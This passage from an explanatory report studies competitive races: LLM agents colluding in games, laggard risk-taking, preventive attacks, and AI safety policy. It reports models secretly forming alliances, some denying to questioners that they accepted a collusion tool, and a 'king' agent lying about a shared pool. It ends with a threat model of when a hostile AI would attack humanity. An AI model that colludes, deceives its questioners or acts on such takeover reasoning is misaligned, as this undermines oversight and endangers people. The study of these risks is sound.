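Accepting a tool did not guarantee an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 percent of the time, and Claude always refused. As a result, only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

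Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effect of alliances in sequences of 50 games with four small open-weight models. With the private channel, partners challenged other players' claims 31 percent of the time instead of 98 percent, and their average score tripled from about 10 to 32 points a game. Most of their messages shared cards, chose someone to target or promised not to challenge each other. But the pairs formed to get ahead of both remaining players, whatever the score, so this is evidence of collusion, not of balancing against a leader. The results with strategic hints are weaker evidence even of collusion, because the hints told the agents to spare their partner and challenge the others.

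In a follow-up, Zeng and Rudzicz asked four newer models, all of which had accepted a neutrally worded offer of a tool, whether they had accepted it. When the questioner could check the record, the models almost always told the truth. When the questioner could see only the model's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A leader that wants to know whether its rivals' agents are working together therefore needs access to the agents' records and can't rely on asking them.

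### A dominant agent that nobody could unite against

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies groups in which one agent has more power than the rest. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120. Each takes some money every round, and whatever remains doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. The group can take $60 a round forever, which is $15 per agent.

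In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 a round from a shared pool. In another version, three agents choose first, and then a "king" sees their choices and can take everything that is left. A third version also lets the king lie about the size of the pool. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models and counted how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds. This survival rate was 73 percent lower with a king than in the equal version, and 87 percent lower with a king who could lie.

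The kings themselves did most of the damage. The more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed. But when GPT-4o or Gemini-3.1-Flash filled every role, the pool survived in all five runs with an honest king.

The three weaker agents couldn't communicate, punish the king or form a coalition, and they chose without seeing each other's decisions. Even if all three took the maximum, the king would still have $30 left in the first round, and they would probably destroy the pool for everyone. The experiment therefore shows what agents may do when they have power over others, but not whether the others would resist if they could. It would test balancing if the weaker agents could talk and reduce the king's share together.

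### How far these results apply

Prompts may account for some of the alliances. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the agents' instructions called the negotiation tool "Collude" and told them to form alliances. Duffy and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions simple in the Diplomacy benchmark, but also tested the effect of changing them. Prompts instructing the model to attack raised Devstral-Small's wins from three in ten games to nine. If a prompt can change a model's play that much, it may also determine whether the model attacks the leader.

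Some models depend on their instructions more than others. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints only 14 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. All eight open-weight models accepted or refused exactly as often as before.

Models may also have learned this behaviour from their training data. Diplomacy is decades old, and the data probably includes advice about stopping a player who is close to winning. A model could follow that advice without working out who threatens it. Duffy and colleagues consider the game resistant to memorisation because it is so open-ended. That is a good reason to doubt that models are repeating memorised moves, but a general rule such as "stop the leader" would apply in almost any position. O'Neill and colleagues avoided real place names partly to reduce the influence of training data,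 although they told the agents in the prompt that the game was a variant of Risk.

An agent that learned from books to balance against a leader might also do so outside a game, since its training would be the same. But it would first have to recognise the situation. In Diplomacy, every player can count the leader's supply centres and knows that 18 are needed to win. In a competition between companies, an agent may lack information about who is ahead, how close anyone is to a decisive advantage, or whether its task includes responding to a leader.

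The samples are also small for these questions. The betrayal rates come from eight games per model. Borah ran each condition only five times and set the models to always choose their most likely answer, so the five runs may have been very similar. *Cooperate to Compete* has more games, but it tested several changes, and a few of its p-values are close enough to 0.05 that another set of games could give a different answer. Experiments with more than two or three agents are fairly new. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes an earlier study's warning that groups of two or three are too small to show how coalitions form.

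A result for one model may not hold for its successor. When the private channel was described as unfair in the offer, GPT-4.1 always accepted it, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted only 6 percent of the time. Newer models weren't always more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always refused that offer, but Claude Opus 5 always accepted it when the prompt didn't mention an observer.

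## Why do competitors who fall behind take bigger risks?

A laggard without allies it can trust can still change how it competes. It can give up an approach that would probably leave it a close second and try one that will probably fail but might put it in front. This is a high-variance strategy, meaning that its possible results, both good and bad, are more extreme than those of the alternative.

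### Why a wider spread helps the laggard

Suppose a leader and a laggard each run one research programme, and whoever gets the better result wins. The results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so most land near the average and very good or very bad ones are rare. The laggard's average is 1 point below the leader's. Both have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, which means that about two thirds of results fall within half a point of the average. If the two results are independent, the laggard wins with probability

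$$P=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the averages, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two spreads, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The laggard's chance is 8 percent.

If the laggard switches to an approach with the same average but a spread of 2, it wins 31 percent of the time. Its worst results are far worse, but in a winner-take-all contest, losing by 4 points is no worse than losing by half a point. The laggard should even accept a lower average in exchange for the wider spread. If the risky approach lowers its average by 0.5 points, the laggard still wins 23 percent of the time. The safe approach becomes the better choice only if the risky one lowers the average by more than 1.9 points.

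The same arithmetic gives the leader a reason to be cautious. If the leader raised its spread to 2 while the laggard's stayed at 0.5, the leader's chance would fall from 92 to 69 percent. But if results follow a bell curve, no spread can lift the laggard's chance to 50 percent as long as its average is lower.

*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of a race with no fixed end picks a safe technology and the laggard picks a risky one. In the two-stage patent race modeled in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is also more likely than the leader to choose a risky path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

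All this depends on the winner taking most of the prize. If customers paid each laboratory in proportion to the quality of its system, the laggard would care about its average quality and would be wrong to give up half a point of it for a wider spread.

Leaders sometimes take risks too. In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, a working paper that became *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2007), Cabral and Anderson model two players who choose how much chance affects the gap between them. Their choices don't change how the gap moves on average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon dominates. This could happen if both do badly when they are level. Suppose two level companies earn 20 each because they keep undercutting each other,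 while a company that pulls clear earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. A coin toss to decide who pulls clear would earn each company 50 on average, so both should prefer it to staying level.

### Copying the laggard's gamble

The leader can copy the laggard's gamble, though it can't narrow the range of the laggard's possible results. If Cedar, the weakest of the three laboratories in the earlier example, bets on an unusual training method, Alder can bet on it too. Both then gain if the method works and lose if it fails, so Alder keeps most of its head start either way.

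In the formula, copying adds a correlation $\rho$ between the two results, and the square root becomes

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the two results rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Laggard's approach | Leader's approach | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (spread 0.5) | Safe (spread 0.5) | 8% |
| Risky (spread 2) | Safe | 31% |
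| Risky, with an average 0.5 lower | Safe | 23% |
| Risky | A different risky approach | 36% |
| Risky | The same risky approach ($\rho$ = 0.9) | 13% |

In this example, copying beats staying safe if the correlation is above about 0.47. Below that, copying doesn't protect the leader enough to justify the extra risk. A leader with plenty of chips can also run the copy alongside its own programme and use whichever turns out better. But the leader has to find out what the laggard is doing early enough to copy it, which gives the laggard a reason to keep its work secret.

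The laggard also has a reason to avoid doing what the leader does. If it copied the leader's safe approach so closely that their results had a correlation of 0.9, it would almost never win. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a laggard may pick a less promising path just because it differs from the leader's. The lead then grows on average. In the example above, giving up half a point for a wider spread increases the average gap from 1 point to 1.5 but nearly triples the laggard's chance of winning, so a lead can grow on average and still become less secure.

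### When a failed gamble ruins everyone

So far, a laggard whose gamble fails has only lost the race. But a rushed AI system could do damage far beyond the company that built it, so suppose that failure can mean a disaster for both sides. To the laggard, winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth $v$, which is between 0 and 1.

If the laggard is careful, it wins 10 percent of the time. If it gambles, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster, and if they escape disaster, it wins 30 percent of the time. The two choices are worth

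$$\text{Careful: }0.1+0.9v$$

$$\text{Gamble: }0.8\,(0.3+0.7v)$$

A laggard that considers defeat as bad as disaster has a $v$ of 0. Being careful is then worth 0.10 and gambling 0.24, so it gambles. If $v$ is 0.5, being careful is worth 0.55 and gambling 0.52, so it stays careful. The two choices are equally good when $v$ is about 0.41.

The same 20 percent risk of disaster is much harder for the leader to justify. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning and a $v$ of 0, being careful is worth 0.9 to it, while even a gamble that guaranteed victory barring disaster would be worth only 0.8. The risk takes away a fifth of whatever a competitor could otherwise expect, so a laggard that hates losing has less to lose by gambling because it expects very little.

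If both sides have a $v$ of 0, the laggard gains 0.14 by gambling and the leader loses 0.34, so both would be better off if the leader offered the laggard 16 percent of the prize in return for not gambling. But the leader has to be able to check whether the laggard has gambled. If the laggard could gamble, lose and still collect its share, the leader would have to offer 41 percent to deter it, and would do better to accept the gamble. Even with perfect checks, there is a commitment problem, because a leader that has won has little reason to hand over anything.

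*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard takes that risk only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind the leader, it takes the risk while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make a race more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second.

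The simple example also shows why capability matters. Suppose $v$ is 0.3. A laggard that can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent by gambling will do so, because gambling is worth 0.41 and being careful is worth 0.37. A much weaker laggard might only be able to raise its chance from 1 to 5 percent. It does better by being careful, which is worth 0.31 compared with 0.27 for gambling. It will probably lose either way, so it cares more about whether the leader wins safely.

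Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer may not reduce the shared risk, and can even increase it, if the competitors weren't yet using the most dangerous version. For example, the laggard with a $v$ of 0.5 refused a gamble with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If safety researchers cut that risk to 10 percent, gambling becomes worth 0.585, more than the 0.55 for being careful. The laggard now gambles, and the risk of disaster from its choice rises from zero to 10 percent. If $v$ had been 0, the laggard would have gambled anyway, and the same research would have halved the risk.

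This is a reason to prefer large safety improvements to small ones, since the laggard in the example starts gambling once the risk falls below about 15 percent. It is a poor argument against safety research in general, because safety improvements encourage gambling only if a competitor knows the risk fairly accurately and is deterred by it.

### How much safety a race costs

A competitor can usually choose how careful to be, not just whether to be safe or reckless. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's safe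 victory is worth $1-e$ (the same as $v$ in the earlier example), where $e$ is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the laggard can just beat it by going down to $s-\Delta$. Winning that way is worth $s-\Delta$ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which gives the leader's safety level:

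$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the lead is larger than $e$, the leader can be completely safe.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. The laggard's safety level would be only 0.2. Although the laggard never wins, its recklessness raises the risk of disaster because the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. A lead of 0.5 would remove the danger.

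If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows it is weak doesn't expect to win often, so the extra danger when it does win matters little to it.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 point to a team's score, so when $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

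| Capability range $\mu$ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they then have no special reason to gamble. It is also safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more to the outcome.

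Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. At an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster to at least 60 percent in all three columns. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is then less likely to be a weak, reckless team. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

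The percentages aren't forecasts for AI. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and each unit of safety lowers its capability by one unit. In practice, some safety work also makes a system more useful, so a company that does such work loses less ground than it would in the model. The team with the highest score also always wins in the model, which leaves out the luck that gives laggards much of their chance.

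### Is it safer to know where rivals stand?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model. Instead of giving victory to the highest score, they used a contest success function:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

Here $k_i$ is competitor $i$'s capability minus its safety level, $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners helps little. When $m$ is high, a competitor with even the smallest advantage is nearly certain to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

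Competitors that learn they are far apart tend to take fewer risks, because the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners, but those that learn they are close may both drop their precautions to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65 percent of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 higher wins 95 percent of the time.

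Whether AI companies should be open about their progress depends partly on which side of that line AI is on. Roussel and colleagues' formula for the frontrunner's chance has the same form, and the uncertainty of 0.1 used earlier corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, where openness would be more dangerous than secrecy. Doubling the uncertainty lowers decisiveness to 5, where secrecy would be more dangerous. Nobody knows the uncertainty of AI research to within a factor of two, and the switching point also moves with enmity and the range of capabilities, so the model doesn't clearly show whether openness would be safer in AI.

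The danger grows if the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side is then only partly responsible for overall safety and leaves more of the work to the other. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, making both sides' precautions count equally cuts the safety level each chooses by up to 45 percent.

### Four races from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, sorted by whether the gap between competitors was large or small and whether the competitors knew it.

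| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race shows how a competitor behaves when it thinks it is behind. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

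A competitor acts on where it thinks it stands, so a laggard that bluffs can make the leader behave as if it were behind. This could easily happen in AI, where companies keep their best models to themselves for months and rivals have to guess how good they are. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb, when the United States feared it was behind Germany but was actually ahead. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

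The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, also illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States drastically increased its spending, and in 1945 it carried out the first test even though some of the physicists still worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which made losing more dangerous, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from greater certainty.

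The cases only illustrate the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it. A country can build a thousand missiles without building them carelessly, and South Africa had hardly any rivals to race against.

### What players did in the 2026 experiment

In principle, experiments can separate these influences better than history can. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development. Each round, Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned them a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

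A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

The game comes from an earlier model in which developers imitate whoever is doing best. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that when the final prize is close and very large, safe development is better for everyone if the risk of a setback exceeds

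$$1-\frac{1}{s}$$

where $s$ is the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one. Safe development spreads by imitation only if the risk exceeds

$$1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would be better off if all acted safely, but most come to act unsafely. One of the experiment's three maximum risks is below both thresholds, one is between them and one is above both, so under this model behavior should differ clearly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent.

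Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate test also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing earlier results, chose Unsafe more often.

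The claim about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses carried out after the predictions had failed. These cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest result is about imitation. In the simplest analysis that included imitation, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence about position is much weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full versions of the analysis, which let the effect of position depend on what both players had just done. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. In the version that accounted for each player's first choice, each step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). If the player had just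 chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates link being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play. In the simpler analyses, which use one effect of position for all situations, the estimated effect is also the opposite of the one in the paper's title.

The rules guarantee that winners choose Unsafe more often than losers, so this result isn't evidence against the title, even though it also seems to contradict it. Both players move at least one step every round, and only an Unsafe choice adds an extra half step, so whoever has chosen Unsafe more often so far is always in front. People who like the Unsafe option get ahead and then keep choosing it, which could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would avoid this problem.

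The setback rule makes the results even harder to apply to AI. Only winners (and players who tied) could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could even do better by losing. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Unsafe, except that one chooses Safe in the first round. That player loses the race and keeps 16.6 points. The winner has 118.4 points but only a 10 percent chance of keeping them, for an average of 11.8.

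The experiment is fairly good evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves, but weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

### Athletes and fund managers

Ice hockey gives a clearer example. A team that is one goal down in the last minutes often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes the team more likely to score and much more likely to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team that is one goal ahead almost never does this.

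Being far behind may affect risk-taking differently from being slightly behind. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, studied professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Lifters ranked just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those near the top or far down the rankings took less. This fits Stafford and colleagues' distinction between a capable laggard and one too weak for a gamble to be worthwhile.

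The evidence on fund managers is less consistent. Investors put most of their new money into the funds with the best results for the year, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to gamble. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that funds that were behind at mid-year increased their risk more than funds that were ahead. The effect disappeared when Busse (2001) used daily instead of monthly returns. Fear of being fired may also discourage a losing manager from gambling, because another bad half-year makes dismissal more likely.

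Like the fund managers, an AI company that falls behind can still have reason to avoid big risks. Its investors might accept third place but not a scandal or an accident, and a company with good customers has something to lose even if it never leads. A company that is running out of money is more like the hockey team, because it has less to lose by gambling.

### Anthropic's rule about pausing

At least one AI company, Anthropic, has openly made its caution depend on its competitive position. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has tied pausing to having a significant lead. Anthropic had previously promised more firmly to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

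Only a leader with time to spare can pause and stay in front, and a company that stops when it is level with its rivals may just let a less careful one take the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. The rule doesn't mean that Anthropic will gamble when it is behind, since continuing at its normal pace is different from choosing a riskier approach.

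But if every company followed such a rule, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in that model. The rule may also rarely apply, since the best public AI models are often too close together on Epoch AI's index to tell which is ahead. A company could have a larger lead in models it hasn't released, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met the condition for a pause.

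## Why would a competitor with much to lose choose a destructive gamble?

A laggard can take a chance on risky research to try to build a better system. A competitor can also attack its rival, by force or sabotage, even if the damage ruins much of what they both have. A rich company or a powerful state can have the same reason to do this as someone with nothing left, because the choice depends on how much it expects to have if it waits.

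A preventive attack is one that a competitor makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The attacker can even be the leader if a rival is about to catch up.

### A leader in decline

Suppose a leader and a rising rival want the same prize, worth 1. If they fight now, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning the whole prize, but the fight does 0.2 worth of damage to the leader whether it wins or loses. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the leader. If the leader waits, the rival's growth will reduce the leader's chance to 60 percent. A fight would then be worth only 0.4 to the leader, and the rival would have no reason to offer more than that to avoid one. The leader attacks now because waiting would leave it with less.

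Both sides could do better by avoiding the fight. If the rival also loses 0.2 by fighting, it can expect only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With an equal split, the leader would do as well as by fighting, and the rival would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. But once the rival has grown, it can reopen the deal and offer 0.4, and the leader will have to accept. A leader that foresees this has no reason to trust the equal split, even if the rival is sincere today. The same commitment problem made Alder's offer to Birch hard to believe.

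Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. He concluded that rational leaders can fail to reach a deal that is better than war for two main reasons. They may be unable to commit to it, or they may know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't and have an incentive to mislead it.

The rival in the example could try paying in advance. Let $s$ be the share of the prize's value that arrives before the balance of power shifts. The rival can hand over all of that, and the leader will later get 0.4 of the rest, so a peaceful deal is possible if

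$$s+0.4(1-s)\ge 0.5$$

which means that $s$ must be at least one sixth. If waiting would reduce the leader's chance to 30 percent instead of 60, $s$ would have to be at least 44 percent. Large and sudden shifts are therefore the most dangerous. Two states that disagree over an oil field can divide many years of income before the balance changes much. If the prize is superintelligence, most of the value comes after the shift, so the rival has little to hand over beforehand unless it gives up something else.

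A concession may also change the balance of power between competitors. If the rival gave the leader some of its AI chips to settle a dispute, the rival would find the leader's next demand harder to refuse.

An advantage for whoever strikes first can cause a fight even if neither side is in decline. Suppose two evenly matched sides are competing for a prize worth 1, each loses 0.1 in a fight even if it wins, and whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time. Each can expect 0.6 from attacking first, and no split of the prize can give both of them that much. If each side lost 0.2 in a fight, it would expect only 0.5 from attacking first, and an equal split would be just enough to keep the peace.

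Overconfidence has a similar effect. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and expects a fight to lose it the equivalent of 20 percent of what is at stake, each will demand at least 60 percent, and no division can satisfy both. AI makes such mistakes more likely because outsiders can't count it like planes or missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It gives private information and commitment problems as reasons to expect a significant risk of war before one state achieves superintelligence, and puts more weight on commitment problems.

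### A laggard that expects permanent defeat

A laggard may have little chance of defeating the leader, but its attack only has to prevent the leader from finishing. Suppose a successful attack makes the two sides level, which is worth 0.5 to the laggard. If it doesn't attack, or if the attack fails, the leader wins and the laggard keeps $d$. The attack also costs the laggard $c$ in retaliation and other damage, whether it succeeds or fails. Attacking is then worthwhile if its chance of success, $q$, is high enough:

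$$q>\frac{c}{0.5-d}$$

| What the laggard keeps if the leader wins | Chance of success needed if an attack costs 0.05 | Chance needed if an attack costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

In most competitions, the loser can try again, so $d$ includes whatever it might win next time. A rival's decisive strategic advantage would remove that chance. A laggard that expects to lose everything permanently needs only a 40 percent chance of success to launch a destructive attack. If it expects to keep 0.4, it would not attack even if success were certain.

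Retaliation deters the laggard only if it threatens something the laggard would otherwise have kept. The threat of losing half its industry would strongly deter a state that expects to live safely under the leader's dominance, but would have much less effect on one that believes the leader would take all of its industry anyway. A state with a great deal to lose may therefore attack if it expects to lose it all by waiting.

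A leader's promise to leave the loser a generous share has the same weakness as any other promise to share the prize after winning. It would be more believable if the laggard kept some means of defending itself.

This reasoning depends on the laggard's beliefs, which may be wrong. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether China would expect American artificial superintelligence (ASI) to disempower it. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, because US security probably won't be good enough to prevent it, so China's beliefs would tend to be accurate. But IAPS also notes that doubts about whether large language models will lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. A government that shares those doubts has no reason to attack yet, although it might change its mind when there is very little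 time left.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to answer this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They listed the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and considered three scenarios in which the pressure for preventive war could lead to an attack. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

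This may seem surprising, since the state without AGI appears more desperate. A possible explanation can be illustrated with invented numbers, where winning is worth 1. A state that already has AGI might have a 90 percent chance of winning and lose 0.1 by fighting, so attacking is worth 0.8 to it. If it lets a rival catch up, it can expect about 0.5. A state without AGI would be attacking a stronger opponent, and it can't be sure that the opponent's project will work. If it would have nothing after the project succeeded but 0.5 after it failed, waiting is worth 0.25 at even odds. If it would lose 0.2 by attacking, the chance of success it needs rises from 40 to 80 percent.

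According to RAND research summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

According to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's edition of the working paper, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes this passage to describe a dilemma for government advisers. Convincing a government that powerful AI is coming may make it both more careful about its own projects and more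 willing to attack someone else's.

RAND's exercises with role-playing officials fit this concern. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the US government in an imaginary AI crisis, and those who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. Participants didn't have to live with the consequences, though, and might be more careful about a real war.

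These are judgements about something that has never happened, and "low in absolute terms" doesn't give a figure. The finding about monopolies is still useful because it means a leader could start the fight even after reaching AGI first.

### Does fear of loss explain the gamble?

In the examples so far, the attacker simply chooses the option with the higher average value. But people also tend to gamble to avoid a loss, even when the gamble has a worse average result. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80 percent of people preferred the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose the gamble, even though it would cost them more on average.

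Two parts of prospect theory affect a declining leader differently. The first is loss aversion: a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The second is that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so somebody who has already lost a fortune may feel that losing a little more hardly matters.

Loss aversion by itself doesn't make the declining leader more aggressive. Suppose it has got used to a position worth 0.7 and counts losses double. If it wins the fight, it ends up with 0.8, a gain of 0.1. If it loses, it ends up with −0.2, a loss of 0.9. The fight then scores

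$$0.7\times0.1-2\times0.3\times0.9=-0.47$$

A reliable equal split would mean a loss of 0.2 for the leader, which scores −0.40. The leader was indifferent between the split and fighting before, but now it prefers the split. It still prefers fighting to waiting, because waiting would leave it with 0.4, which scores −0.60. Only the second part of the theory, that each further loss hurts less, could make the leader turn down a reliable offer of half the prize.

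The theory is also hard to apply to an organisation. A company might compare its position with last year's, with its rival's or with what it promised investors, and the same result can be a gain on one comparison and a loss on another. Its directors may care more about their own jobs than about the company. In a government, advisers and generals may correct a leader's reaction to losses or share it. A coldly calculating competitor in the declining leader's position would also attack, so we can't tell from an attack alone whether fear of loss caused it.

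### When an AI might attack before it is ready

Hostile AI systems could face the declining leader's choice in an extreme form. The earlier thought experiment about AIs with incompatible goals also includes a model of when such an AI would attack. To get what it wants, an AI has to defeat humanity and then defeat every other AI. If all the AIs are equally strong, its chance of final victory is

$$\frac{P(t)}{N(t)}$$

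where $P(t)$ is its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at time $t$, and $N(t)$ is the number of AIs by then, including itself.

Suppose the AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year. Whether it should wait depends on how quickly other AIs appear.

| Years waited | Chance against humanity | Final victory if the number of AIs grows 1.5-fold a year | Final victory if the number triples each year |
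|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

If the number of AIs triples every year, the AI's prospects get worse each year even though it is getting stronger. Its best option is to attack immediately, even though it has only a 1 percent chance of success. The same would be true if its chance started at 10 percent or 0.001 percent, as long as rivals multiply faster than that chance grows.

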